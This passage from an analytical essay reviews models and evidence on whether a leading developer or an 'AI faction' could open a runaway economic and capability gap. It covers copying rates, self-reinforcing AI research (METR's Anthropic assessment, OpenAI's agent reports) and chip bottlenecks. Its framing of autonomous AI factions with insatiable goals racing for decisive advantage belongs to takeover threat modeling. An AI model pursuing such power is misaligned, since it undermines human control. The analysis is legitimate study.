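Suppose first that the leader has all the hardware it can use. A deployment gap of 1 adds β to the technology gap each year, and copying removes a fixed share of it, so the deployment gap can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|. That technology gap can in turn sustain a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times as large. If this round trip yields more than the original 1, both gaps keep growing. That happens when

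βρ > λx·λz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It stalls when the leader can't get enough hardware, but a slower loop through income remains. The leader's higher income buys more hardware, which lets it run more AI and learn more from it, and this raises its income again. With fast investment, the gaps widen through this loop when

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

This is the loop through which a shortage of chips can protect the leader.

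Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of values. In one, called the scaling wall, AI progress brings little further advantage. All three λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so βρ is 0.005, far below the 0.0625 needed for divergence. With μ at 0.01, the income loop is also much too weak to cause divergence. If the leader starts with a gap of 0.25 in technology, deployment and hardware, which is a 28 percent lead in each, its income starts at 1.65 times the follower's and falls to about 1.06 times after ten years.

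The development flywheel example also has negative λ values, all −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, about 20 times the threshold of 0.04. Hardware soon becomes the limit, and the income loop takes over. With μ at 0.1, βμ is 0.09, above its threshold of 0.02, so the gaps still widen. Starting from the same 28 percent leads, the leader is about 22 times as rich as the follower after ten years and becomes more than 100 times as rich during the thirteenth year. In this example, each unit of AI is only as productive as a human worker.

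The hardware limit slows this divergence. The logarithm of the income ratio doubles about every four and a half years when hardware is scarce, whereas it would eventually double about once a year if hardware were unlimited.

In a third example, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, a hardware limit keeps the leader from running away. All λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4, so βρ is 0.08, above the threshold of 0.0225. The gap would grow if a new supplier gave the leader all the chips it could use. But μ is only 0.05, which is too low for the income loop to sustain itself, so the gap slowly shrinks, halving in about 32 years. Two AI factions could therefore stay close for years only because neither can get enough chips, and an observer might wrongly conclude that copying kept them close.

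### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. During that time, the model added up to an extra 1 a year to each gap, so the largest head start could produce about a sevenfold lead in technology.

The simulations let investment respond either quickly or slowly. When it responds slowly, the leader's better technology raises its income at once, but the factories and equipment that would raise that income further take years to build. A lead that would eventually make the leader ten times as rich makes it only about five times as rich at first. This delay gives the follower time, but when hardware is plentiful, it doesn't turn a widening gap into a narrowing one.

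Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the two blocs converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap, fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
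| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to go from equal output to 100 times as much in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its output on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

The remaining runs, about 28 percent of the total, diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap. On average, their leaders were only about 30 percent richer than the followers after 20 years. These runs meet the formal definition of a decisive economic advantage, but a leader with so small a lead is hardly unstoppable.

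A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. This follows from the equations, because the tests for divergence don't include the size of the lead. A larger lead only makes a runaway outcome happen sooner. The model therefore can't show whether the real world has a threshold below which leads close and above which they grow.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through income and hardware, and two through the development flywheel alone. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it, though some runs with it took only three years.

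### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma also took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, restarted them from the point where the leader was five times as rich as the follower, and let the follower intervene. The more effective policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. It also slows the leader's research and its learning from use.

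The strong version of this policy kept the gap below 100-fold through year 20 in 92.8 percent of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 11.5 percent of runs with it. A weak version succeeded in 30.1 and 3.0 percent of runs, respectively. Even the strong version of a second policy, which tried to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, succeeded in only 19.3 and 0.8 percent.

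The follower did better by acting earlier. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if the follower began soon enough. But the gap is still small at that stage, so the follower has less evidence that the leader is building a runaway lead.

The contrast between 92.8 and 11.5 percent depends partly on how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but positive values of λx range up to 0.5, so the policy can stop technology from reinforcing its own growth only in runs where that feedback was already weak. A policy of cutting the leader off from most of its computing power, or of stealing its best models every few months, might lower λx much more.

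The high success rate in the other runs also needs some caution. It comes from only about 80 runs, many of which reached a 100-fold gap late. Delaying the gap past year 20 counts as success, even if the leader would have reached it in year 22. Most successes were clearer than that, though, because the final gap was below 50-fold in 85.5 percent of these runs.

### What the choice of ranges decides

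The shares in these results are not probabilities, because the range chosen for λx determined the direction of most runs in advance. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws should have been positive. Because λz is always negative, a positive λx makes λx·λz negative. Every such run diverges, since βρ can't be negative and therefore always exceeds that product.

About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (about 78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, 82 (about 5 percent) reached one, and more than half converged. These two rates are more useful than the overall share because readers can combine them with their own views about self-improving AI. Under Sytsma's other assumptions, someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that λx is positive would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time, rising to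 about 70 percent for someone who put that chance at 90 percent.

The upper limit of 0.5 is shaky. Sytsma derived it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up AI research, assuming that half of software progress matters and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result is a difference between two growth rates, but the equation multiplies λx by the gap. A leader that is barely ahead therefore gets almost none of this advantage, and one that is far ahead gets several times as much. The advantage in the equation matches the derived difference only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

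The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence, because their product averages 0.25, whereas λx·λz can't exceed 0.108. Each range runs from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that neither is based on data. With negative λx, about 86 percent of draws would diverge if hardware were unlimited. Only about 5 percent reached a 100-fold gap, so limited hardware must account for much of the blocs' closeness. Applying the model to AI factions therefore requires knowing how quickly a leader could get more chips.

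Other ranges are based on human behaviour. Sytsma based how fast deployment gaps close partly on smartphone adoption, which rose from 10 to 50 percent over four years. An AI faction that controls its own machines might adopt a better system in days. The hardware ranges, which depend on how long it takes to build chip plants and data centres, probably apply better to such factions.

The model also leaves out factors that matter more among AI factions. In the version with slow investment, both blocs save the same share of output, so a faction with insatiable goals can't gain by reinvesting more. The model has only two blocs, so weaker factions can't combine against the leader. Sytsma assumes that people stay in control of their AI, and the equivalent assumption for an AI faction is that all its members keep working for its common goal.

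### Catch-up that depends on the size of the gap

A constant λx produces implausible results in a long enough simulation. In the development flywheel example, the leader would be nearly two million times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer cases would diverge and the rest would settle at a large but finite gap.

A lead that stops growing can be harmless or overwhelming, depending on where it stops. For example, suppose the technology gap x is the natural log of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, and that it follows dx/dt = 0.1x − 0.05x². A small lead then widens until it levels off at x = 2, where the leader's technology is 7.4 times as good as the follower's. If the second coefficient is 0.02 instead, the lead levels off at 148 times.

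Catch-up could instead weaken as the gap grows, as in Bostrom's cycling analogy. A small lead might then close while a large one kept growing. The RAND model excludes this case too.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that does some research of its own and also closes a fixed share of its capability gap with the leader each month by copying. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month on some scale of capability, the follower's own research adds 1 point, and copying closes a tenth of the gap. The gap then settles at 10 points, whether it began at 2 or at 50, because at that distance copying adds 1 point a month, just enough for the follower to keep pace.

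The gap stays finite because the speeds are constant. If both sides did their own research ten times as fast while copying still closed a tenth of the gap each month, the gap would settle at 100 points. As in the earlier toy model, a catch-up rate that is high enough when growth is slow can be too low when growth is fast.

Followers that depend on copying also slow down as they approach a leader that has stopped, because less is left to copy. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The figures are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81 percent from them.

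Copying also does little for a follower once it is in front. Gan considers a 36-month pause during which the follower secretly continues and the leader never responds. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, about four months after it resumes, because the follower has no one left to copy and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's. Copying could thus keep several AI factions close behind a leader without allowing any of them to replace it.

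### When improvements spread through a network

A model of the gap in capability between factions can't show whether the whole field is speeding up, because two factions that stay level might both be progressing slowly or both be close to superintelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models capability itself, first for one developer and then for several that learn from each other.

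The central quantity resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each infected person infects. For AI research it is

R = χ·a/σ

Here a measures how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next generation of models after testing and integration. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size in the next development cycle, and if R is below 1, the effects fade.

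In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R starts at 0.75. As models become better at research, more of their work reaches the next generation, and R rises to about 1.06. It then falls because the remaining discoveries are harder. Even this brief, weak self-amplification shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence to about 12 years, from 72 years in a scenario without any feedback.

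More money or computing power can speed up research without changing R. But once research is very fast, the length of a development cycle limits how quickly improvements can compound. If R is 1.15, their effects can grow by at most 15 percent a year with one-year cycles, or about 59 percent a year with 0.3-year cycles. If two AI factions have the same R, the one with shorter cycles could therefore pull ahead.

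For several developers, Burtsev replaces R with a matrix whose entries give how much one developer's improvement contributes to its own or another's later progress. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which improvements across the network multiply each cycle, once each developer's share of them has settled. If the radius is above 1, the network amplifies improvements even if no developer could do so alone.

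Suppose three equal AI factions each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6 and each pass 0.25 of every improvement to each of the other two. Each faction's improvements would fade in isolation, but with this sharing the three together multiply each improvement by 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 per cycle.

In this simulation, sharing speeds up the whole field and narrows the gaps between factions. If one faction makes an advance worth 1 unit, in the next cycle it gains 0.6 from it and each of its two rivals gains 0.25, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.35. One cycle later the gap is about 0.12, while the three factions' combined gain has risen to 1.21. Without sharing, both the gap and the combined gain would have fallen to 0.36 by then.

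Gaps between factions can grow even when they share gains. Among equal factions, a gap shrinks only if the internal number minus the transfer to each rival is below 1. If three factions each had an internal number of 1.3 and passed 0.1 to each rival, total gains would multiply by 1.5 per cycle and gaps by 1.2. Progress would speed up across the field, and any faction that got ahead would extend its lead.

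### Closed, open and global competition

Burtsev compares three networks. In the closed one, laboratories share little, and the leader's internal number is exactly 1. In the open one, every developer's internal number is below 1, but they share a great deal. In the global one, rival blocs invest more and learn from each other more slowly and less evenly. The table gives the time until the first developer in each network reaches AGI and then superintelligence.

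| Network | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The global network reaches AGI first because it puts in the most effort. The open network then overtakes it, despite putting in a third less effort, because its members' improvements build on each other. In the closed network, the gap between laboratories gradually widens as the leader's internal advantage accumulates.

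Burtsev chose all these values for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. Without feedback, the model would reach AGI in 2050, a date based on surveys of experts. The open network is faster than the closed one despite having less effort and a longer delay, so its stronger transfers must account for the difference. Nobody has measured how strong such transfers are. A closed laboratory with a higher internal number could be faster than either network.

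The models' assumptions also lead to opposite long-run outcomes. Burtsev gives every developer the same ceiling on capability, so followers must eventually catch up unless someone discovers a new approach that raises the ceiling. The basic RAND model has no ceiling, so a self-reinforcing gap never stops growing.

Sharing findings could also change how hard developers try. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. If all of them published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. They would therefore slow to the pace they would choose together. In one example, the period of rapid progress lasts 18 months when three laboratories race, but would last 69 months under a common limit on research.

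That is a much larger slowdown than the 20 percent reduction in effort in Burtsev's open network. If openness reduced effort by the larger amount, it would probably slow the field instead of speeding it up. The effect depends on developers caring about a catastrophe that would also hit them. An AI faction that feared losing control to its own successor would have a similar reason to slow down. A faction willing to gamble its existence on getting ahead would have less reason to, but would also gain little from racing if its rivals received every discovery immediately.

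## Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up AI research

In the RAND simulation, nearly all the 100-fold gaps came from runs in which better AI helped the leader improve its AI faster than the follower could copy. For that to happen, AI has to speed up AI research enough for the gains to compound, and the leader has to keep much of the speed-up to itself. Researchers have studied the size of the speed-up much more than how much of it the leader keeps.

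### Multiplying around the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their test uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

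Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and the research produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Existing algorithms also affect research directly, because past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself if

(direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of capability on discoveries) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

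The left side is the exponent p of the earlier growth equation, applied to algorithms instead of resources. Burtsev's reproduction number measures something similar for one development cycle at a time.

To use the available data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

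The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computation, and a model trained with ten times as much computation scores about 15 points higher.

The remaining factor is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort. Since the other two factors multiply to 6.5, this one has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

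Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56. On this estimate, the loop amplifies other sources of progress but can't keep research accelerating by itself.

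The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes labour, which is only one input to research. If labour and experiments each count for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles that effort, which is about 4 percent per point. On the other hand, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

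The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table recalculates the threshold for several of the estimates the paper lists, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 15% |
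| 10-fold (highest estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. That estimate covers every stage of training, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which published estimates are used, and other researchers could reasonably choose different ones.

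An AI faction might employ no human researchers, and the paper offers a way to estimate the effect. If developers divide their budgets efficiently, the effect of capability on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number γ (gamma). Older data suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. If AI took over the third of training costs that developers have spent on researchers' salaries, and nothing else changed, the product of the three factors would be between 0.33 and 0.65. For the product to reach 1 on these figures, AI labour would have to take up at least half of all research spending, which is more than replacing every human researcher would achieve, and much of the rest goes on computing power for experiments.

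### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provided the historical baseline in a 2020 paper on whether ideas were getting harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) summarises their finding that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research. In the growth equation, the exponent for technology without AI researchers is well below 1.

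Progress can still speed up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the return to research, usually written r. Suppose also that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research at any given moment. If r is 1.2, progress then becomes 12 percent faster each time efficiency doubles. If r is 0.8, it becomes 16 percent slower.

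In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from past data that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. They also find possible ways around two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the computing power that experiments need.

Researchers at Epoch AI are less sure that the data can support a conclusion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) present estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. Ho and Whitfill consider the measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect.

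Agreement between papers on r is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledge that both their model and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. All these figures describe how fast ideas have become harder to find, but they come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they give little indication of how well AI researchers can replace people.

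An r somewhat above 1 would widen a lead only slowly. In the example above, an r of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent p of about 1.17. A faction that started 10 percent ahead would be 23 percent ahead once its rival's software had become 100 times as efficient. That improvement would take the rival about four years if its software efficiency tripled each year.

### What OpenAI's agents do

Past data can't settle how useful AI researchers are, so the developers' own records matter. OpenAI published a first set in September 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people.

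These figures count hours of work, which are an input to research, and OpenAI expected research to speed up less than they suggest. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

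In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

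Research would go 1.85 times as fast if AI did 46 percent of all the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, but the success rate doesn't justify that estimate, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and somebody has to check the results. As agents improve, researchers also give them harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents became much more useful. The rise from 23 to 46 percent is good evidence that the agents improved quickly in 2026, but it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models improved.

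The unevenness limits the overall gain. If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast and can't help with the other half, the whole job takes just over half as long as before. Further gains depend on whether AI learns to do the remaining work.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much faster the models themselves were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

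Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

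According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. A rival that saw only public releases might therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. But Anthropic also uses computing power to test ideas before it trains a final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting the increase in computing power for experiments brings AI's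 share below half.

Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. To triple the speed of progress with labour alone, a developer would need 7.4 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments grows by the same factor as labour, tripling both is enough. In this model, a faction with very productive AI researchers but few chips would gain much less from those researchers than Anthropic has.

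New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models' scores had risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

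Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Capability depends on both training computation and software, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally for software research, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the figure needed today at around 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

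The match is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own speed-up, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. If the rise from a fourfold to a 12-fold gain was real, it would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent threshold as long as Anthropic's models improved by no more than about seven ECI points over the same period. If labour is only half of research effort, the limit is between three and four points.

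If the pace of progress doubles, it need not keep rising. Cotra's argument implies that AI has to become more and more helpful just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before and each new discovery takes more work than the last. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

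Outsiders can't check much of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

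### The shortage of controlled trials

A controlled trial randomly assigns which tasks people do with AI and which without, so it can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at a company during the year, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. METR has run such trials with software developers. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while newer data suggest that later models speed them up.

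The method has since become unreliable, so the newer results are weak evidence about the size of the gain. More and more developers refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, and they probably include many of those whom it helps most. Others run several agents at once and can't say how long each task took. The trials also tested only programming, which is just part of AI research. Testing the models themselves is also difficult, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

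The most useful trial for measuring the feedback loop would give research teams models of different strength and compare their progress, to estimate directly how much an extra ECI point adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though they expect this to be expensive. They mention a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour, and a survey asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

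### Faster algorithms without broader abilities

The loop could become self-sustaining and still leave much of the world unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI can check its own results far more easily in programming and mathematics than in less clearly defined work.

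Such an acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process 100 times as efficient, total computation falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

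A faction with a large lead in narrow capability could therefore be far ahead in designing models but only slightly ahead in running factories or defending its data centres. Narrow progress might still lead to broader capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while working to improve benchmark scores, discovers a way for models to learn new tasks from very little data.

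### Who keeps the speed-up

A research tool that speeds up every developer equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but a tool that only the leader has widens the lead. Suppose two developers each double their capability every six months, and the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If the leader alone gets a tool that doubles its speed, it will be eight times as capable as the follower after a year.

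Developers sell much of the AI that speeds up their own research, so competitors can use it too once it is released. If the leader in this example uses the tool for two months before the follower can buy it, the leader ends up about 2.5 times as capable, and that ratio then holds. If a later model doubles the speed of research again and the follower again waits two months, the ratio rises to 4. A fixed delay before release therefore widens the lead by more each time research speeds up, even though both developers eventually get every tool.

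Some of the speed-up may be harder for rivals to buy. OpenAI's researchers say that agents are especially good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems, which competitors don't have. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that its rivals don't yet know everything behind its progress. An AI faction that never sold access to its best model could keep even more of the speed-up to itself, for as long as the model didn't leak.

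Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the speed-up from automated research stays with the leader, and no published measurement tests that figure. METR examined only one company, and OpenAI reported on itself with different measures. METR's estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, but neither of its explanations for the drop implies that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors. A direct test would need the same assessment at several developers over the same months, including their unreleased models.

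## Chips, power and factories as limits on a leader

Even a faction that kept its whole research speed-up to itself would need chips to test its ideas, electricity to run those chips and factories to make more. A model can improve in weeks, but a chip plant takes years to build. How much this limits a leader depends on whether better thinking can replace hardware or is useless without more of it.

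### Complements and substitutes

Economists often describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

For AI research, F is total research effort, K is computing power for experiments, and L is cognitive labour by people or AI systems. These letters had different meanings in the earlier models. γ is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), the form Tadepalli used for Anthropic.

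Suppose γ is 0.5 and a faction's cognitive labour grows from 1 unit to 100 while its computing power stays at 1. If σ is 2, its research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2.

Suppose a rival has the same computing power but only 10 units of labour, a tenth of the leader's. The leader's research effort is seven times the rival's if σ is 2, but only 9 percent greater if σ is 0.5. If the leader also had twice the rival's computing power, with σ still at 0.5, its effort would be slightly more than double the rival's. When the inputs are strong complements, a lead in research can't get much larger than the lead in whichever input is scarce.

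The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham summarises a result by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that an economy can automate one task after another and still grow at an ordinary rate if each task strongly complements the others. Cunningham himself expects output to double every year or so after AGI, until fixed inputs such as land, energy and minerals limit it.

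### Can AI researchers make do with the chips they have?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. If AI replaces human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed, better algorithms can keep increasing research effort when σ is above 1, but research effort hits a ceiling when σ is below 1. With that ceiling, progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could also have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

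The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use it in place of staff will buy much more of it per employee. In the data, each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58 percent rise in research computing per employee. That puts σ at 2.58, which means computing power and staff are strong substitutes.

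A second version of the model produced the opposite result. It counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, because a method that works on a small AI model may fail on a big one. Its estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

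Both versions start from the fact that wages took up a shrinking share of research spending. The first uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply over the decade, so companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input whose price was rising fastest, which suggests that they could not do without it.

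Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. An error in the ratio does no harm if it is the same factor every year, but nobody has shown that it is.

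The first estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of computing. An alternative method in the paper's appendix lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. But a σ of 0.89 would be a loose limit. With γ at 0.5, research effort could grow to around 300 times its starting level, compared with twice for a σ of 0.5.

More recent work has not settled the question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that without bottlenecks, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. They think the limited evidence rules out such an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to grow this way. Better algorithms alone would not remove this limit, because they reduce the computing needed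 for experiments and training runs by the same factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks that complement each other, but leaves the computing needed for experiments to future work.

Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. A faction that could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size could run ten times as many on the same chips. If experiments were the bottleneck, its research could be up to ten times as fast. Its rivals would still face the old limit until they learned to do the same.

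### The supply of new hardware

Whatever σ turns out to be, a faction that wants to run more AI systems needs more chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, supplying Nvidia, AMD and others. Park (2026), in the Korean article *TSMC: "No Sign at All of Slowing Chip Demand"*, reports that demand exceeded supply even after TSMC had checked whether its customers had enough money and electricity to use the chips. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027.

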